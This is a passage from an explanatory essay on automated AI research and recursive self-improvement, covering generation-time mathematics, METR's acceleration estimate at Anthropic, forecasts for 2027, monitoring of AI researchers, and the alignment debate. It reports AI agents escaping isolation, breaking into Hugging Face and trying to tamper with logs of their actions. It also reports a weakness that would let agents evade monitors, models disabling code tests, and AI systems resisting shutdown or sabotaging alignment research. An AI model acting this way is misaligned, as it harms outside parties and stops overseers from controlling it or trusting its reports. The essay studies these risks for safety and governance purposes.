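Later that month OpenAI published its record of how perplexity had improved in pretraining, the main stage of training. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. This could help show whether a company is speeding up, but Gwern's objection still applies, because a small improvement in perplexity might bring an important new ability or make little difference.

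### Ord on the length of each round

In the equation from the third section, software improves itself at every instant. If the condition for acceleration holds, software quality reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord objects that real feedback takes time, because an AI system has to design, train and test each improvement before using it in the next round. He calls the length of one round the generation time and shows how much the outcome depends on it.

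Let *A*ₙ be capability after *n* rounds, and let *f* be the gain from one round, which can depend on how capable the system already is:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite after any finite number of rounds, however quickly *f* grows. Capability can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds finish before that date. This requires the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … to be finite, where *T*ₙ is the length of round *n*.

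If rounds have a fixed length, or can never get shorter than some minimum, the sum of their lengths is infinite and singular growth is impossible. If each round takes half as long as the last, like the doublings in Chalmers's speed explosion, the sum is finite. The sum is still infinite if rounds shrink towards zero too slowly. The table shows four cases in which the first round takes six months.

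| Length of rounds | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 1,000 rounds | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 5 years | 500 years | Infinite |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on (6 divided by *n*) | 18 months | 45 months | Infinite |
| Each 10 percent shorter than the last | 39 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| Each half as long as the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

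Singular growth also requires the improvements to add up without limit. If the gains are 1, then ½, then ¼ and so on, capability never rises by more than 2, even over infinitely many rounds. But equal gains in every round are enough if the rounds get shorter fast enough. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular exactly when both conditions hold.

This makes singular growth much harder to achieve than the continuous equation implies. In one of the third section's examples, software was doubling every two or three weeks after 42 months, and reached infinity less than five months later. If the improvements that matter need a training run of a month or more, growth can't follow the equation through that last stretch. Ord says feedback loops can take anything from seconds, for redesigning the tools around a model, to decades, for inventing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process.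 He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same.

The theorem is also relevant to the difference between seed AI and automated machine-learning research, because training runs set a minimum generation time that a program editing itself might not face. This supports the view that automated research would bring a less sudden change than seed AI, but only to the extent that the important improvements keep requiring long training runs.

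The theorem does not mean that the change would be slow. Suppose rounds always take six months, but the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. After eight rounds, or four years, capability has grown about 69 billion-fold. This growth is faster than exponential but not singular, which Ord considers the default result once feedback comes in rounds. For the first 12,000 rounds, the second row of the table also stays ahead of the third, even though only the third can produce singular growth. Institutions would have to respond long before round 12,000, so it matters little to them whether growth is mathematically singular.

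Ord thinks the generation time will probably fall for a while and then reach a minimum. If each generation improves capability by the same percentage, growth would first speed up and then settle into a faster exponential, until the system approached some ceiling. For example, if each generation is 50 percent more capable than the last, one generation a year makes AI 1.5 times as capable after a year, while one a month makes it about 130 times as capable. A minimum generation time of a month would rule out singular growth but still leave very little time to examine each generation.

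He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times. The dates of new models are an imperfect guide to those times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Those projects may have overlapped, so the last model may have been developed with little help from the one before it. The real generation time would then be longer than the gap between the two.

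Measurements over a limited period can't prove whether growth will become singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the pattern could continue forever without the measure becoming infinite.

### What the capability measures show

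The best recent evidence about the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still directed the research.

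On this index, as in the third section, equal gains in points correspond to equal *multiples* of training compute. If a year of progress used to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, a year at twice the rate is equivalent to a hundredfold increase.

However, the estimate is fragile. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another is that its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up.

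Whether Anthropic's progress looks like a jump or a continuous acceleration also depends on which of its models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that someone who looks only at the public models can make a case for a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. He thinks that reading is untenable once the unreleased models are included.

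This uncertainty already affects one attempt to manage the pace. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in November that it might soon meet the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, writes that she read the published version and thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's main estimate was that progress had sped up by a factor of about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. If progress accelerates continuously, there may be no obvious moment at which a rule like this should take effect.

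METR's time horizons have also risen steeply. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 two forecasters at the AI Futures Project lowered their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. A horizon that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold in a year, compared with about 4.5-fold at the earlier estimate.

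But METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, so the tests can't reliably measure longer horizons. Ord also points out that a time horizon is somewhat like the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred and then one in a thousand, that average grows tenfold each time, while the success rate rises only from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack creativity or learn much less efficiently than a person does. So although a steep rise in time horizons is good evidence of rapid progress in a certain kind of computer work, it is poor evidence that general intelligence is approaching infinity.

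### The forecast for 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which automated research produces superintelligence within a few years. Its authors later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029. By April, it was mid-2028.

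The group's next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Then METR's assessment came out, and five days later the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), headed "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. All of the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

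The group reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", meaning its judgement about what to try, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for automated work gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. These methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which the group's main model includes. That model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold figure, and a later date when they also required a match with the slower pace of May 2026.

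Several methods point to roughly the same year, but some of them rely on the same redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One weakness of the February date is that in August even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November. Keeping only the futures that match it makes sense if the model is basically right, but a surprise of this size is also evidence that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues discuss several explanations and say that they couldn't reach strong conclusions. Their update is good evidence that a slow change has become less likely, but much weaker evidence for any particular month.

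Others looking at the same developments are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50 percent, and thinks some people are overreacting to news they should have expected. Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. In a joint interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, both thought the difference was not huge and that the world needed a plan either way.

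The strongest objection to the short forecasts comes from OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI, which Naam compares with the forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Benchmarks favour tidy problems with answers that a program can check, and METR's finding about Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks. If Naam is right, models may be getting better at tests twice as fast without a matching speed-up in open-ended research. But Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its staff's work, so his evidence doesn't directly cover the company where METR found the acceleration.

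Christiano, the leading defender of continuous progress, now expects that progress to be very fast. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He also said that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) writes that this is remarkably close to the picture Christiano might have given in 2016, apart from the dates.

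## Would people outside the laboratory see it happening?

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team in a basement could build a seed AI without anyone else noticing. The companies now automating machine-learning research employ thousands of people, fill enormous data centres and publish reports about their own progress, so there is good reason to expect more warning than the classic argument allowed for, though a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Outsiders may also know that a company is automating its research without knowing how fast its AI is improving, and the company itself may not know everything its automated researchers are doing.

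### What outsiders can see

Hardware is the easiest part to observe, because a large data centre needs land, electricity and permits. If AI improved only when companies bought more chips, outsiders could track its progress fairly well by counting chips. But the software feedback loop runs on chips a company already has, and a data centre looks the same from outside when a laboratory switches some of its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers. Outsiders know about the 100-fold increase in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to AI coding only because OpenAI reported it.

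An outsider counting chips would not have seen the acceleration at Anthropic, because it didn't come from faster growth in training compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that number very uncertain.

Counting staff is becoming less useful too. Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering for it at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI said in November that its research organisation used 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collect these figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They warn that such ratios measure how much work AI does and have an uncertain connection to research progress.

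Outsiders can also test the models that companies release, but companies use new models themselves first. In 2025, most of the researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought the best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Erdil argued that companies couldn't afford to hide their best work, because their valuations depended on investors believing they had a technical lead. Davidson thought this might change once internal systems did most of the research, since a company could then gain more by keeping its best model from rivals than by selling it.

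By autumn 2026 the gap mattered because METR's estimate for Anthropic depended partly on three unreleased models. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the documentation for a public model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. Readers of the company's documents were therefore not far wrong, but they depended on numbers that Anthropic had chosen to publish. A fixed delay also hides more as progress speeds up. If outsiders see everything four months late and the pace doubles, they miss what would previously have been eight months of progress.

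Some well-informed people underestimated the change. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People inside the companies had been saying publicly that progress was getting faster, but outsiders couldn't check this and many discounted it.

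Most people are even less likely to notice. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional early in 2026, Dean Ball imagined a bystander watching one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another, a few minutes later, at 300. A motorsport enthusiast would know that the second car was close to a record, but the bystander would see two very fast cars. Ball thought the public would similarly notice if automated research produced something altogether new, but might not notice a faster version of what AI companies were already doing. He expected the automation of AI research to happen without any single recognisable event and "almost entirely behind closed doors", and thought commentators might even conclude that it had failed.

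### What companies report, and what they could report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard information to officials and outside auditors. Some of it would help forecasters judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, such as how far compute, data and long training runs hold research back. Companies would also report the fraction of research contributions that AI makes and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, to help detect the start of an explosion. Finally, they would explain how they decide to give AI systems a wider role in research, how people oversee those systems, and what has gone wrong.

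They also suggest that independent evaluators test models before a company starts using them internally, or work inside the company, much as resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants. If evaluators first see a model shortly before its public release, it may already have spent months helping to build its successor.

The list from Cunningham and colleagues is more technical. Besides the figures from the third section, they ask for the training compute of models made since 2024, which outsiders can now estimate only roughly. They also want each company's total yearly research spending and an index of what research inputs cost, since compute gets cheaper quickly while salaries don't. To find out how well labour replaces experiments, a company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of each. That would be expensive, so they suggest instead asking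 managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Outsiders need to know how a company divides its research budget. Suppose its staff and its compute for experiments triple in a year, while the compute it uses to run AI researchers grows 100-fold. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of the budget. With their method, total research input grows about 4.3-fold if AI researchers account for 10 percent of the budget, and about 8.6-fold if they account for 30 percent. If algorithms also become ten times as efficient that year, r is about 1.6 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Someone who saw only the improvement in algorithms couldn't tell whether the company was well above the threshold for accelerating progress or barely over it.

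Existing law requires little of this. Chan and colleagues examined rules including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They concluded that mandatory reporting either doesn't adequately cover a company's use of AI for its own research or doesn't specify which indicators the company must report. Pistillo and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in November. They add that companies' published model reports describe each model at its public release but don't cover how much of the company's research AI now does.

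More laws may follow. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers over AI. Officials would find such powers hard to use well if they couldn't see how far automation had gone. On 16 November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require companies to report how much they have automated their research.

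For now, the public relies mostly on voluntary reports, and their quality varies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey in the assessment provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI fully automated it. That objection looks stronger now, since METR's later assessment found that the pace of research had doubled while people still directed it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case also relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

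METR's autumn assessment was a great improvement because its staff could examine internal data and interview researchers. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement. Pistillo and colleagues note that a plan to verify how much compute Anthropic devoted to safety was also dropped partway through the assessment. METR is somewhat independent because it relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it free access to their models.

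Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought it would be worse to help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable objection to full publication, though convenient for a company with commercial secrets to protect. It is a weak objection to the confidential reporting that Pistillo and colleagues propose, because governments could see the evidence without rivals seeing it.

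### Whether developers can follow their AI researchers

AI systems that do research leave a long written record of code, experimental results and messages, which should make them easier to follow than a program that silently rewrites itself. Many current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Developers use other AI systems to read much of this material and flag anything suspicious.

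The record is useful only if it reflects what the models are doing. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, write, citing the company's documentation for Astra, that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. Behavioural tests also have limits. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

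AI agents can also produce far more text than people can read. When OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, the agents produced 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to finish.

Automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then review about 50, or one in every one to two million transcripts overall. OpenAI's figures imply that people review between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding transcripts.

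These small fractions don't prove that oversight is poor, because most of what a coding agent does is routine. The quality of oversight depends on whether the monitors pass on the right cases and whether people recognise the problems in them. Apollo has tested some monitors by inserting faults into records of real AI activity, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

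Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting faults throughout a company's AI activity, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, and reporting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports already do something similar when they project fictitious weapons onto security staff's X-ray screens. Apollo would presumably benefit from more demand for such tests, but the gap is still real. Reviewers may do better when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate somewhat how well they usually catch faults.

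A second proposal is to report how long people take to deal with a problem after it starts. During an OpenAI incident in September, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers could handle only 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them. A company would surely assign more people in an emergency, but nobody knows whether it could find enough who understood the work.

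So far, people still set the broad direction of research and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. Their approval may not mean much if they mostly accept what AI recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been favouring. How much the agents influenced these choices depends on how often people would have chosen the same option on their own. In November Anthropic said it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as AI does more of the research, but did not say which. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions they will not hand over, and to report any case in which an AI system made one anyway.

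### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on tests of their hacking ability, supposedly isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, agents coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that one of the two models involved was still in development, so outsiders could not have tested it beforehand.

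According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then acknowledged this publicly.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, for two weeks on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its safety standards. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement but started ten days later, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*. The company also separated its research systems further from the internet and expanded its monitoring. Profile.ru reports that the monitoring needs extra compute equal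 to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use, which is a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

A second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found several weaknesses, which the company fixed. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, about three weeks after its most advanced training had restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

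These events give some support to the view that a gradual change would be manageable. The agents caused real but limited harm, and the company stopped valuable work twice within a few months. It also paid for more monitoring, let outside researchers investigate, and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A seed AI that went from harmless to unstoppable in a day would have left no time for these responses.

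But OpenAI learned of the most serious incident late, and the first pause did not prevent a second escape. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the company alone decided when to end each one. On 22 October, when training had been running for three weeks, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

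Other companies' responses are harder to judge. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR's assessment, which ran until 29 October, found that Anthropic was still improving at about twice its earlier rate. A few weeks is too short to show whether the call had any effect, but the company's best-documented response so far has been to let outsiders measure its pace rather than to slow down.

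The July attack was also unusually easy to notice, because it had a victim outside the company with strong reasons to report it. If an AI doing research secretly changed how its successor was trained, there would be no such victim, and only the developer's own reviewers and any outside evaluators with access could notice. The events of 2026 are therefore decent evidence that companies will respond to public and embarrassing failures, but much weaker evidence that anyone would catch a hidden failure inside the research process.

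## What does each camp conclude about how hard alignment is?

An automated researcher that secretly changed its successor's training would be most dangerous if its aims differed from its developers'. The classic argument suggests that preventing such a difference is almost hopeless, because a sudden rise in intelligence would leave developers only one try at alignment. If automated research instead produces a series of successors over several years, developers can practise on weaker systems first. People disagree about how much that practice would help, and about whether automated researchers will speed up alignment research as much as other research.

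### The argument that there is only one try

The fullest recent statement of the pessimistic case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, a novelist who works at MIRI, defended the book against Collier's review in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, using a summary of its argument by Peter Wildeford. With one unstated step added, the argument has six premises:

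1. AI will eventually far surpass people at everything.
2. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing their parts, and do not know how to give them the values they want.
3. Training for general competence gives an AI aims of its own, which will not match human values.
4. Almost any aims give an AI a reason to gain power and to remove people as a threat.
5. If a misaligned AI is strong enough to take over, its developers get no second try.
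6. What developers learn from weaker systems will not be enough to get that first try right.

So if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone dies.

None of these premises is about the speed of progress. The fifth is nearly true by definition, and Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The argument depends mostly on the sixth. Wildeford compares the task to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency at the first attempt. But a student who had spent years defending computers against steadily better hackers would have a much better chance, and Collier objects, roughly, that AI developers could be in that position.

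### What weaker systems can teach

As the first section explained, Collier thinks continuous progress would give developers more than one try. In her view, the "one shot" claim holds only if present AI systems are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it, and the book never defends that assumption.

Harms replied that the book's case does not need an intelligence explosion. The AI in its fictional scenario can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity, and he says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way on purpose. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have only just detected. Engineers would know a lot from earlier space missions, but they would have only one attempt to deflect it, because a miss would kill everyone. He thinks work on present AI is similarly relevant but insufficient. Developers would learn something from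 an AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

Collier replied in the comments that she had overstated the book's reliance on an intelligence explosion. She still thought its scenario needed a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. She suggested that the crux was whether gradual progress gives developers more than one try.

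In the book's scenario, developers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours, during which it develops ways of thinking that their monitoring tools cannot follow. Collier saw this as the kind of break that the argument needs. She asked why lessons from earlier models would be irrelevant if Sable only did what those models had done, but more intensely.

One defender answered by quoting the book's example of chatbots that companies had trained in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. A safeguard that works for one way of expressing an idea may fail for another. Another commenter described how supervision could fail without any dramatic change. A humourless overseer might supervise an earnest model well, then fail to notice that its words had changed meaning after it learned sarcasm. Collier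 agreed that past mistakes are a reason to be very careful, but pointed out that supervision has often worked too.

Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't give anyone a second try at the decisive system. But we can't infer much about the chance of success from this alone. Engineers often build a large bridge correctly the first time because what they learned from smaller bridges still applies. The disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from systems too weak to win a conflict with humanity still hold for a system that could win one.

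One reason to doubt it does not apply to bridge building. An AI that would lose a conflict with humans has little to gain from starting one, so it may behave well whatever its aims are. Harms thinks the first AI able to take over might also be the first to put serious effort into scheming (pursuing a hidden objective), though he says this is hard to predict. If he is right, developers could see years of good results from systems that never had a reason to misbehave.

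Automated research has mixed effects on this problem. If a successor arrives every month instead of every year, developers have twelve times as many systems to learn from, but only a twelfth of the time to study each one before the next arrives.

### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gave a more specific reason to expect lessons from weaker systems to fail. He predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would start to work well far outside the situations it was trained for, but its good behaviour would not carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn".

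His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but the apes evolved a desire for food and sex rather than for descendants. For a long time the difference hardly mattered. Then people became intelligent enough to invent condoms, which let them satisfy their desire for sex without having children.

Soares thinks the same thing will happen in AI because ability and alignment get different kinds of feedback. Many different training tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, since inaccurate thinking fails almost everywhere. Yudkowsky similarly says that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions. Nothing similar corrects an aim that fits all the training examples but differs from the developers' aim elsewhere.

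To show how this could mislead people, Soares imagines a company called OpenMind. It trains an AI to follow instructions in many simulated environments, to let certain characters shut it down, and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. When the AI's abilities start to generalise, the training that made it reason well still works, but the AI begins to resist being shut down because that would get in the way of whatever goals it has.

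Like his argument about a threshold in general intelligence, this one doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Soares also expects models to do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, so good test results would barely change his mind, which he admits is inconvenient. A technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him that he is wrong, and so could AI systems that pass certain levels of ability without a turn, though he can't say in advance which levels. The claim is therefore very hard to test in time. It could still be true, but it has to rest mainly on the evolutionary analogy and the argument about feedback.

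Quintin Pope's reply is probably the strongest, because it explains the human case differently. Steven Byrnes summarises it in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate. Pope argues that people pass ideas to one another at a far higher rate than other animals. Language models also take in human ideas at a high rate, so AI has already taken the step that set people apart, and there is no reason to expect another sudden jump of that kind.

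Byrnes answers that for knowledge to grow, someone has to pick out the good ideas and build on them, as well as passing them on. An AI that could do all three might go far beyond human knowledge. When he wrote, he thought publicly available models could judge whether an idea made sense, but their judgements did not accumulate because models did not retain them after a conversation ended.

Automated machine-learning research could change that. AI systems propose many modifications, experiments identify the ones that work, and the successor's weights retain the benefit. Pope's reply is therefore less reassuring about a working research loop than about a language model by itself. But the loop would accumulate gains over many generations, so the turn might be less sharp than Soares imagined, and developers could test each generation.

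Collier is also hopeful because she thinks leading models absorb human values and ways of thinking from the human writing they learn from. When chatbots flatter users into dependence, she notes, the cause is ordinary, since flattery makes money by keeping people engaged. Harms doubts that anyone knows what motives, if any, lie behind a chatbot's behaviour. He also disputes that current methods work well, since some models still quietly disable the tests meant to check their code.

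Human writing does seem to make it easier for an AI to understand what people value, but Soares never thought that would be hard. He worries about what the AI will pursue, and a model can give excellent answers to moral questions without being motivated by them. Collier's point would be stronger if models also kept human-like motives after long training that rewards results. Experiments could help determine whether they do.

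### An AI researcher's own alignment problem

A seed AI would have some advantages in keeping its goals. An agent with a goal has a reason to make sure that its rewritten self shares it, and an AI that understood its own code might be able to copy its goals unchanged.

Even that turned out to be difficult in theory. Harms mentions MIRI's work on "tiling agents", which approve successors that share their goals and can approve successors of their own. Suppose an agent approves a successor only if it can prove that the successor's decisions will be good, and the successor acts on proofs in the same formal system. The agent then needs to know that whatever this system proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P*. The agent therefore can't give general approval to a successor that reasons as it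 does. It can approve one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation has to use a weaker system than the last.

Collier writes that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected an AI's values to change suddenly as it improved itself. But Harms remembers the main worry being that nobody knew how to specify the right values. If he is right, an AI that could preserve its goals perfectly would be good news only if those goals were good to begin with, because it would preserve bad goals too.

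An AI that trains a successor can't copy its goals directly into the new model, because nobody can yet read goals from a model's weights. The AI therefore faces much the same alignment problem as its developers.

One danger is that AI systems drift from their intended aims over successive generations. Suppose each successor has a 95 percent chance of keeping those aims, and no later generation recovers them once they are lost. The chance that they survive 20 generations is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent per generation, it is about 82 percent. Developers would do better if they noticed and corrected the drift, so the outcome depends heavily on how good their tests are.

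The change might also be deliberate. A misaligned AI researcher could try to give its successor its own aims, but that would require it to solve much of the alignment problem itself. It could more easily do its alignment work badly on purpose, since it would only have to leave a flaw that the developers miss.

An AI might also prefer not to build a successor whose aims it cannot control. The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in 2024 that AI systems would have many of the same reasons as people to fear a more capable system with different goals, and so might not want to improve themselves. Good and Chalmers had both allowed for this reluctance.

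Salib raises a valid objection to the assumption that any sufficiently capable AI will start a feedback loop. But AI systems' reluctance to build successors gives developers little protection at present, because current models help build their successors when told to, and a company could retrain one that refused. The reluctance would also disappear when people needed it most, once AI systems learned to align successors with *themselves*.

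### Can AI do the alignment research?

Automation could also make alignment easier, if AI becomes good at alignment research before it becomes able to take over. Christiano's 2022 response to Yudkowsky supports this hope. He argued that by the time an AI could decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have greatly advanced human research or have killed people in more ordinary ways. Soares, by contrast, thought that catastrophic abilities might come before AI could do much to improve itself (see the second section).

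So far events have favoured Christiano, since AI now does a large share of the work at leading laboratories and has not taken over. But much of that work makes models more capable. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models that help build their successors can give alignment researchers the same help.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks there is a real chance that we can. His intermediate goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, because people alone may not be able to do enough of it in time. He thinks this could fail if people can't tell good research from bad, if AI systems scheme and sabotage the work, or if developers devote too little time and computing power to it. He suggests starting with empirical research, where experiments provide some feedback.

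Two groups have since tried this. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents a problem meant to resemble people supervising an AI more intelligent than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, some of which were wrong. The score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

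Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent right and the student would get 80 percent if trained on correct labels. A new method that gets the student to 75 percent scores 0.75, because it closes 15 of the 20 percentage points between them.

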